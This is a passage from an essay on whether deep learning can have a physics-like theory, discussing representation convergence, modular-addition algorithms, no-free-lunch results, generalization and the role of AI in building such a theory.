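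Depth also tends to inflate the measured similarity between networks. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 12 layers each give 144 comparisons, and two with 48 layers each give 2,304, so the best match tends to be higher for deeper networks by chance alone.

Gröger and colleagues corrected both errors by repeating the whole analysis many times with the captions shuffled, so that they no longer matched the pictures. They set the zero point at the score that only 5 percent of the shuffles exceeded. If that score is 0.5, for example, a raw score of 0.6 becomes (0.6 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2. They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed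 near 0.85.

This doesn't overturn Huh and colleagues' main results, which used nearest neighbours, but it does support a narrower interpretation of them. More capable models increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours, but they don't agree on how far apart the neighbours are. Gröger and colleagues named this weaker claim after Aristotle. They say the trend in CKA largely disappears, which is a fair description, although a correlation of 0.45 remains.

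The agreement may also extend beyond small neighbourhoods. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) joins all the inputs into one tree for each network, with the shortest possible total length, and checks how many links two networks' trees share. According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), larger models share more links, but the trend weakens when the links must also have similar lengths. The networks thus agree more on which inputs are linked than on the distances between them.

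*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar representations are not enough to infer a single underlying reality, because the networks might share spurious correlations. This objection matters less for a theory of deep learning than for philosophy, because theorists would want to explain the shared structure even if it came from people's habits in posting pictures online.

### Two ways to add on a clock face

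Networks can share a representation and still use it differently. The best-studied example is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so that 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add modulo 59 and found two different algorithms.

Both algorithms begin by placing the numbers around a circle. When counting in twelves, each number n can sit at 30n degrees, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°.

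The "clock" algorithm adds the angles. The total is 390°, which is the same as 30°, the position of 1. The network has only the coordinates of the points, so it uses the rule

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

and a similar one for the sine. For 10 and 3, the cosine is 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87, which is the cosine of 30°. This requires the network to multiply one input by the other.

The "pizza" algorithm takes the point halfway between the two numbers, which requires only addition. For 10 and 3, this midpoint lies in the 15° direction from the centre. The midpoint of 0 and 1 lies in the same direction, and that of 4 and 9 lies in the opposite one. All pairs that add up to 1 have midpoints on a single line through the centre. Pairs that add up to 2 have theirs on another line, 15° further round, and so on. The network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on, which is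 like finding which slice of a pizza a point is in. Opposite slices count as the same answer, so the network needs something like an absolute value, which its simple nonlinear steps can easily produce.

The pizza algorithm has a weakness. The numbers 1 and 7 are on opposite sides of the circle, so their midpoint is the centre, and so is that of 2 and 8. The network can't tell these pairs apart, although their sums differ. In general, each algorithm gives every possible answer a score, and the right answer's score is

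clock: 1
pizza: |cos((A − B)/2)|.

The pizza score is 0.97 for 0 + 1, 0.26 for 10 + 3, and zero for 1 + 7, because 1 and 7 are opposite each other on the circle. Networks avoid this problem by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that a pair that is opposite on one circle is closer on another. When Zhong and colleagues left one pizza network with a single circle, it got 33 percent of the sums right, compared with 91 percent with three circles.

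Which algorithm a transformer learns depends largely on the strength of its attention. Attention multiplies values by weights that depend on the input, so it can supply the multiplication that the clock algorithm needs. Zhong and colleagues varied attention strength from zero, where every position gets the same fixed weight, to its normal level. Networks with weak attention mostly learned the pizza algorithm, while those with strong attention mostly learned the clock. Wider networks needed stronger attention to learn the clock, and some networks seemed to mix the two algorithms.

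In Beatty's terms, this is mostly the weaker kind of contingency, since different conditions lead to different outcomes. But circles were less common than the two algorithms suggest. Only 34 percent of the one-layer networks that reached perfect accuracy had clear circles, and for networks with two to four layers the figure was 6 to 12 percent. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nevertheless calls the circle a robust regularity across studies of modular addition. Part of the difference may come from Zhong and colleagues' strict standard for what counts as a circle.

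Random starting values also matter, but theorists can describe how. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained two-layer networks with 512 neurons to add numbers modulo 23. Each neuron's response to the numbers became a wave with a single frequency. The 11 possible frequencies compete within each neuron during training. The researchers proved, for a simplified version of the network, that the frequency that wins is the one that starts out strongest and best aligned between the neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. Each neuron's frequency therefore depends on its random starting values, but in run after run the neurons together cover all 11.

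### Whether the two algorithms are one

In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues argue that the clock and pizza networks don't differ in any important way. They trained hundreds of networks and examined whole groups of neurons with the same frequency. In both kinds of network, the signals going into these neurons formed the same flat disc, the shape that the pizza algorithm's midpoints make. They also found the disc in a clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. They concluded that the pure clock algorithm is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

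Their own appendix shows a remaining difference between the two kinds of network. A midpoint stays the same when the inputs are swapped, so a small change in either number's representation should have the same effect on a pizza network's score for an answer. Zhong and colleagues had found 99 percent symmetry in their example pizza network and 33 percent in their clock network. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues measured this symmetry across their networks, the two kinds differed strongly, by 0.78 on a statistical scale where zero means no difference. On the same scale, they differed by only about 0.03 in which pairs of numbers activated their neurons most. The two kinds of network thus have nearly the same representation at one stage but respond somewhat differently to changes in their inputs.

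*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that its modular-addition networks all got clock-like results on another of Zhong and colleagues' tests, whatever the seed or learning rule. The test measures how much the right answer's score depends on the distance between the two numbers being added. The results ranged from 0.976 to 0.990, where 1 means no dependence. This consistency is impressive, but it doesn't prove that the networks multiply as the clock algorithm does, because Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also found high results in another type of network, which receives the two numbers side by side and represents them on a doughnut-shaped surface instead of a disc.

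McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that all these networks carry out the same algorithm when it is described more abstractly. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how to find a number from its remainders. Suppose someone adds 10 and 9 on a 12-hour clock, and knows only that the answer leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 and of 3 when divided by 4. The first remainder narrows the answer to 1, 4, 7 or 10, the second narrows it to 3, 7 or 11, and only 7 is on both lists. In a network, each frequency similarly makes some answers more likely than others, and together the frequencies single out the right one.

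This description is specific enough to test, unlike one so vague that it fits any two of the networks, such as "they add numbers". McCracken and colleagues calculated that the number of frequencies a network needs should grow only with the logarithm of the modulus, and they found this in clock networks, pizza networks and simpler ones. The clock and the pizza are therefore the same algorithm at this level of description, though they differ in their individual multiplications. Predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong requires the more detailed description.

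Large language models also represent numbers on circles, even for ordinary addition, according to *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026). When asked which month comes six months after August, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B reuses its base-10 mechanism for adding ordinary numbers, even though language models are known to represent the months on a circle of twelve. So researchers can't safely infer how a model computes an answer from what it represents.

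### Testing for a shared algorithm

The evidence supports similar performance in many settings and, for more capable models, increasingly similar neighbours. For algorithms it comes mostly from toy tasks. A direct test in language models could go as follows:

1. Train twenty models that differ only in their seed, and another twenty with various architectures and training texts.
2. Choose a task that the models could do in several ways, such as adding two-digit numbers, and trace how some of them do it.
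3. Fit a linear map from one model's internal values to another's, using some of the sums, and check that the second model still works normally when it receives the translated values.
4. On new sums, move an intermediate result, such as the last digit, from one model into the other, and see whether the answer changes as the proposed algorithm predicts.

The last step extends the test in which Lindsey and colleagues replaced the representation of Texas with that of California inside one model. It is stricter than comparing neighbours, because the second model must use the transplanted value as the first does.

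If transplants worked between seeds but failed between architectures, the algorithms networks learn would be contingent only in Beatty's weaker sense, and theorists could hope to predict them from the conditions of training. If transplants often failed between seeds too, even where the map worked well, the best available law might be one that gives the probability of each outcome, like the laws Sober suggested for evolution.

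## Whether the record of other sciences is a guide to deep learning

A reader of LawrenceC's review asked whether there will be a theory of biology. Behind the question is a possible argument against a theory of deep learning:

1. Biology and psychology have no theories like those of physics, although people have studied both for well over a century.
2. Neural networks resemble organisms and minds in the ways that prevented such theories.
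3. So deep learning probably won't have such a theory either.

Biology and psychology mostly lack theories like those of physics. Hamilton's sex-ratio formula and Shepard's law of generalization have most of the features of a physical theory, but each covers only a small part of its science. Beatty attributed the lack to the accidents of evolution, Rosenberg to the complexity of organisms, and Meehl to tests that even a worthless theory could pass. The record of these sciences is a guide to deep learning only if the same causes operate there.

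Training keeps whatever lowers the loss, much as selection keeps whatever helps an organism reproduce, and neither process requires a tidy design. Freeborn (2026), in *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning*, argues that networks by default learn a patchwork of disconnected parts that each work locally. Many solutions fit the data, training usually finds a patchwork first, and there is little pressure to replace it once the predictions are good enough. Freeborn thinks more unified solutions can appear, but typically only when something strongly favours simplicity. If this is right, a general theory might describe how networks train without describing how any particular network works.

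The argument also depends on choosing biology and psychology as the comparison. Simon and colleagues point instead to the history of engineering. Steam engines came before thermodynamics and helped to motivate it, and the theory went on to explain much more than engines. Inventors developed aeroplanes largely by trial and error, and the aerodynamics that followed led to better aircraft and helped to explain how birds fly. These precedents are encouraging, but there are others. Breeders improved crops and livestock for thousands of years before genetics explained their success, and genetics looks much less like mechanics.

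### What is easier about studying networks, and what is harder

Deep learning differs from biology and psychology in several ways that affect its chances of having a physical theory.

| Feature of deep learning | Marks it helps | Marks it hurts |
|---|---|---|
| People know the equations of training | Derivation | None |
| Researchers can record everything | Exact prediction | None |
| Small experiments are cheap to repeat | Exact prediction, known limits | None |
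| Engineers keep changing the networks | None | Wide scope, known limits |
| People produced much of the data | None | Derivation, wide scope |

Knowing the equations that govern a neural network is of limited help in explaining how it works. Physicists know the equations that govern the atoms in a liver, but nobody derives how a liver works from them. However, a computer can follow a network's equations step by step by training the network, whereas no computer can simulate a liver atom by atom. Deep learning theorists can therefore compare every approximation with the network's actual behavior.

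Complete records also help less if nobody knows what to look for in them. Simon and colleagues concede that most large-scale statistics of a network don't obey a simple, general law, or don't seem to until someone plots them against the right quantity. Jonas and Kording could record everything that happened in their video-game chip, but the standard methods of neuroscience still didn't reveal how it worked.

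A clearer advantage of deep learning is that its experiments are easy to repeat. Lenski's bacteria took decades to evolve, and no psychologist can rerun a childhood, but a researcher can train a small network hundreds of times and change one thing each time. Companies seldom train their largest models more than once, though, so theorists have to extrapolate from smaller models to the ones people most want to know about.

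Deep learning theorists can derive some rules mathematically, but unlike biologists, they study systems that engineers keep redesigning, so they may have to redo the work. One example is a rule for setting the learning rate. If an engineer using gradient descent with random batches doubles both the learning rate and the batch size and halves the number of steps, the network follows nearly the same path. For example, 10,000 steps at a rate of 0.1 with batches of 256 should give about the same result as 5,000 steps at a rate of 0.2 with batches of 512. Theorists can derive this rule by treating training as a smooth path with random jolts. But the rule doesn't carry over to Adam, another training method. In 2022 Sadhika Malladi and colleagues extended the theory and argued that with methods like Adam, the learning rate should grow only as the square root of the batch size, so doubling the batch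 size multiplies the rate by about 1.4.

The training data raise a different problem, because text records what people chose to write, and no known principle implies what it contains. If theorists have to explain why text has the structure it does, they will need some linguistics and psychology, and psychology's lack of exact theories will be an obstacle as well as a discouraging precedent. But they may not need to explain it. Cagnetta and colleagues predicted how fast the loss falls with more training text by measuring two of the text's statistics, without a theory of why people write as they do.

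### What the no-free-lunch theorem proves

No method can learn from every kind of data. Suppose a program has seen three pictures, each labeled "cat" or "dog", and has to label a fourth. Of the 16 ways to label four pictures, two agree with the three labels it has seen. The fourth picture is a cat in one and a dog in the other. If all 16 are equally likely, the program has a 50 percent chance of being right whatever rule it follows. In 1996 David Wolpert proved more generally that all learning methods do equally well on examples they haven't seen, averaged over every possible way to label the data. This result is known as a no-free-lunch theorem.

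*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) explains that the problem with applying this result to real life is its assumption that every labelling is equally likely. If that were true, the known labels would be no evidence about the others. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) show that real data are very different. They measure complexity using Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given file. The chance that this program is at least 21 bits shorter than the file is less than one in a million for a random file, but real data sets can be compressed by far more than 21 bits.

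Goldblum and colleagues argue that neural networks have a matching preference for simple patterns. They converted tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays, into images and used them to train networks designed for photographs. The tables had none of a photograph's spatial structure, yet the networks compressed the labels well enough for the researchers to guarantee much of the networks' accuracy on new examples.

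The theorem proves only that a successful learning method must suit its data. It doesn't prove that each subject needs its own specialized method, as people often claim, because the same method may suit many kinds of data. Wilson (2025) points out in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that deep learning has moved away from specialized methods, and calls the range of tasks that transformers can learn from examples in a prompt unprecedented.

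### What random labels prove

Statisticians used to explain a model's success on new examples by the limited range of patterns it could fit. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, introduce the idea with mangoes. Suppose someone plots a few hundred mangoes by colour and softness and finds that a straight line separates those that taste good from those that taste bad. A straight line is unlikely to do this by luck, so it will probably work for other mangoes too. A curve flexible enough to wind around every mango could separate them however they tasted, so its success on these mangoes would be no evidence that it works on others.

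Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, found that neural networks, like the flexible curve, can fit even random data. They replaced the labels on 50,000 small photographs in ten categories with random ones. A network with about 1.6 million parameters still learned all the labels, and training didn't take much longer than with the true labels. It got 9.8 percent of new pictures right, about the same as guessing. When trained on the true labels, the same network also learned every training example, but it got 86 percent of new pictures right.

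The network could have memorized the true labels as it did the random ones, so a limit on what it can fit doesn't explain why it generalized. Sterkenburg and colleagues stress that the classical theorems are still true, but their conditions don't hold for networks like this one. The usual techniques for discouraging memorization can't be the main explanation either, because adding them raised the network's accuracy only from 86 to 89 percent.

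Zhang and colleagues changed only the labels, so an explanation of generalization has to take the data into account. Their results also show that the data alone can't explain it. A plainer network with about 1.7 million parameters, without the layers that suit photographs, learned every true label in the same training set but got only 52 percent of new pictures right. That was 33 points lower than the network with those layers, and since the pictures were the same, the gap must come from the networks.

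Many theorists now think that training tends to find the simplest function that fits the data. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the classical theorems concern how much a whole class of models can fit, and say they know of no comparable theorem about the simplicity of a single model. How simple a model is also depends on the language used to describe it. The curves sin(αx) have only one adjustable number, but the right choice of α can match any set of labels on suitably placed points. A bias toward simplicity therefore helps only if the data are simple in the same sense, and why they are simple also needs explaining. Guarantees like those of Goldblum and colleagues are likewise useful only when the labels can be compressed.

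Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss several possible explanations. One is that the world is simple, but they think this is too general to explain much. Another is that people made the data simpler by how they collected and sorted them, which is plausible for equally sized photographs in ten clear categories but less so for all the text on the internet. A third is that the explanation differs between kinds of data. Sterkenburg and colleagues report that Robert Batterman and James Woodward argued for an explanation of this kind in 2025, proposing that photographs of the real world have particular statistical patterns, including power laws, that deep networks are well suited to exploit. A theory of data made up of such local findings would resemble Brandon's picture of biology, in which researchers must measure the important facts again in each new case.

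### Whether the missing theory is a theory of data

A reader commenting on *Quick Paper Review* considers existing deep learning theory fairly impressive, and thinks its failure to explain much about the leading language models is evidence that the important complexity lies in the data. If the theory of learning were worse, the reader argues, we would be less sure where the complexity was. The reader thinks a theory of data should, for example, let us predict which tasks are similar. Writing Ruby code is obviously more like writing Python code than like designing a jet turbine, but nobody has a principled way to work this out in advance from the loss functions for the three tasks.

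LawrenceC replies that theorists in 2016 also had sophisticated mathematics that turned out not to apply, so finding that it still doesn't apply ten years later is not much of a discovery. LawrenceC adds that the no-free-lunch theorems are as much about the learner as about the data, since a rock learns nothing from any amount of data. The reader also seems to assume that an adequate theory must exist, and so must be about data if it isn't about learning. LawrenceC asks why there should be an adequate explanation at all.

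Simon and colleagues think people need both theories and count both as part of learning mechanics. They point out that images and sounds have similar statistics, and that networks often seem to learn from a small set of statistics, though nobody knows in general which ones.

The two networks' scores of 86 and 52 percent on the same pictures support LawrenceC's point about the learner. But successful architectures, such as convolutional networks and transformers, do about equally well on the same pictures, so the data may explain most of what they have in common.

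Whether an explanation must exist depends on how short it has to be. A complete record of a training run explains the result in a sense, but is far too long to be a theory. The success of learning-rate transfer is evidence that some aggregate quantities have short explanations. How a model writes Ruby may still have no short explanation, because it might depend on thousands of separate facts about Ruby.

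### Momentum or fitness

AI safety researchers had a similar argument earlier. In 2018 Richard Ngo asked whether intelligence is more like momentum or more like evolutionary fitness. Physicists can define momentum with an exact equation and prove things about it. Fitness is just as important in biology, but biologists have no simple equation for an organism's fitness in terms of more basic traits. Ngo didn't expect anyone to find one, because fitness depends on nearly everything about an organism and its environment. He called the view that intelligence is more like momentum "realism about rationality", and doubted it partly because human minds and neural networks are messy.

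Ngo was thinking mainly of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose researchers were working on mathematical theories of ideal reasoning. One of them, Abram Demski, replied that intelligence is probably more like fitness, but that this doesn't matter much. Biologists still have a theory of evolution that explains why organisms are alike in so many ways, and have used the idea of fitness to build further theories, such as the theory of altruism between relatives. To Demski, dismissing a theory of intelligence was like saying that biologists don't need to know about evolution.

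Another reader thought that imprecise theories are useful only for questions close to the theory itself. Engineers can build a search engine from logic gates through many layers of design because each layer is reliable enough that they can ignore the ones below. Evolution explains why overusing antibiotics makes them less effective, but that is only one step from the theory, and errors would add up over many steps. Daniel Filan was more optimistic and expected a theory of reasoning with limited computing power to be about as neat as electromagnetism, where people still have to measure the properties of each material. A further comment pointed out that even momentum isn't well defined in some of the curved spacetimes of general relativity, and that scientists often build successful mathematical models on fuzzy concepts.

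Ngo later separated the question of how lawlike the best description of intelligence will be from the question of whether intelligence still makes sense when taken to its limit, as perfect rationality. Ngo's main doubt was about the second. Einstein learned a great deal by imagining ever higher speeds, but Ngo wasn't sure that imagining an organism with an unlimited lifespan or unlimited offspring would have helped anyone discover evolution. Malthus arguably did something similar by asking how populations grow in the long run, but Ngo thought the main insights might have come from observing particular organisms. Demski partly agreed, but said that the institute's researchers started with ideal reasoning in order to make it more realistic, for example by studying how a reasoner with limited computing power could improve.

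In deep learning, the answer may depend on the quantity. The loss and the sharpness are like momentum, because anyone with the network and the data can calculate them from a formula. Honesty is more like fitness, because it depends on the whole model and on the situations the model encounters. Exact results may still be possible in special cases, since Hamilton calculated fitness for insects that mate where they hatch. Ngo's doubt about limits is also a weak objection to learning mechanics, because theorists can define an infinitely wide network exactly and check how closely real networks approach it.

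### If AI builds the theory first

Some people see no point in working on a theory because they expect AI to understand itself before we do. Simon and colleagues gave three answers in April 2026. They said that theory is already useful and will become more useful. They thought AI was unlikely to solve the problem suddenly and by itself, and expected breakthroughs to come from human scientists working with AI. They also argued that people who want to oversee AI systems will need a theory that humans can follow. LawrenceC considered this three-part answer their weakest reply to sceptics, largely because of doubts about how useful the theory is now.

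Their expectation about human scientists is hard to judge, because working with AI can mean very different things. If an AI system found the main ideas of a mathematical proof by itself and experts only checked and simplified the proof, people would be involved, but the discovery would hardly have needed them. A theory of deep learning might come about the same way.

A scientific theory is harder to check than a proof, which a computer can verify line by line. Theorists of deep learning also have to decide which quantities matter and which approximations are good enough. But the cheap experiments that help human theorists would help AI systems too. An AI system could propose a formula, train a thousand small networks and drop the formula if the results disagreed, without needing a laboratory. Deep learning may therefore be one of the easiest empirical sciences for AI to pursue alone.

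The result might be a theory that people can't follow. None of the four marks of a physical theory requires that people understand it. Suppose an AI system started from a few principles and derived, in ten million steps, how often a new language model would lie. If such predictions kept coming true, engineers could use the theory, and it would have more of the four marks than most theories in psychology. But it would fail Simon and colleagues' requirement that a theory be intuitive, and nobody would understand any better why models lie. Philosophers already disagree about a similar question, whether neural networks that predict a phenomenon well can also help people understand it, which Beisbart (2025) tries to settle in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*

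For overseeing AI, a theory that nobody can follow would be a poor substitute for one that people understand. People could test its predictions, but only in situations they thought to try. To know where it would fail, they would have to understand its assumptions or trust an AI system's account of them. But people may sometimes find a simpler version. The full mathematics behind learning-rate transfer is long and tedious, but LawrenceC points out that much of the result follows from a simple model of linear networks.
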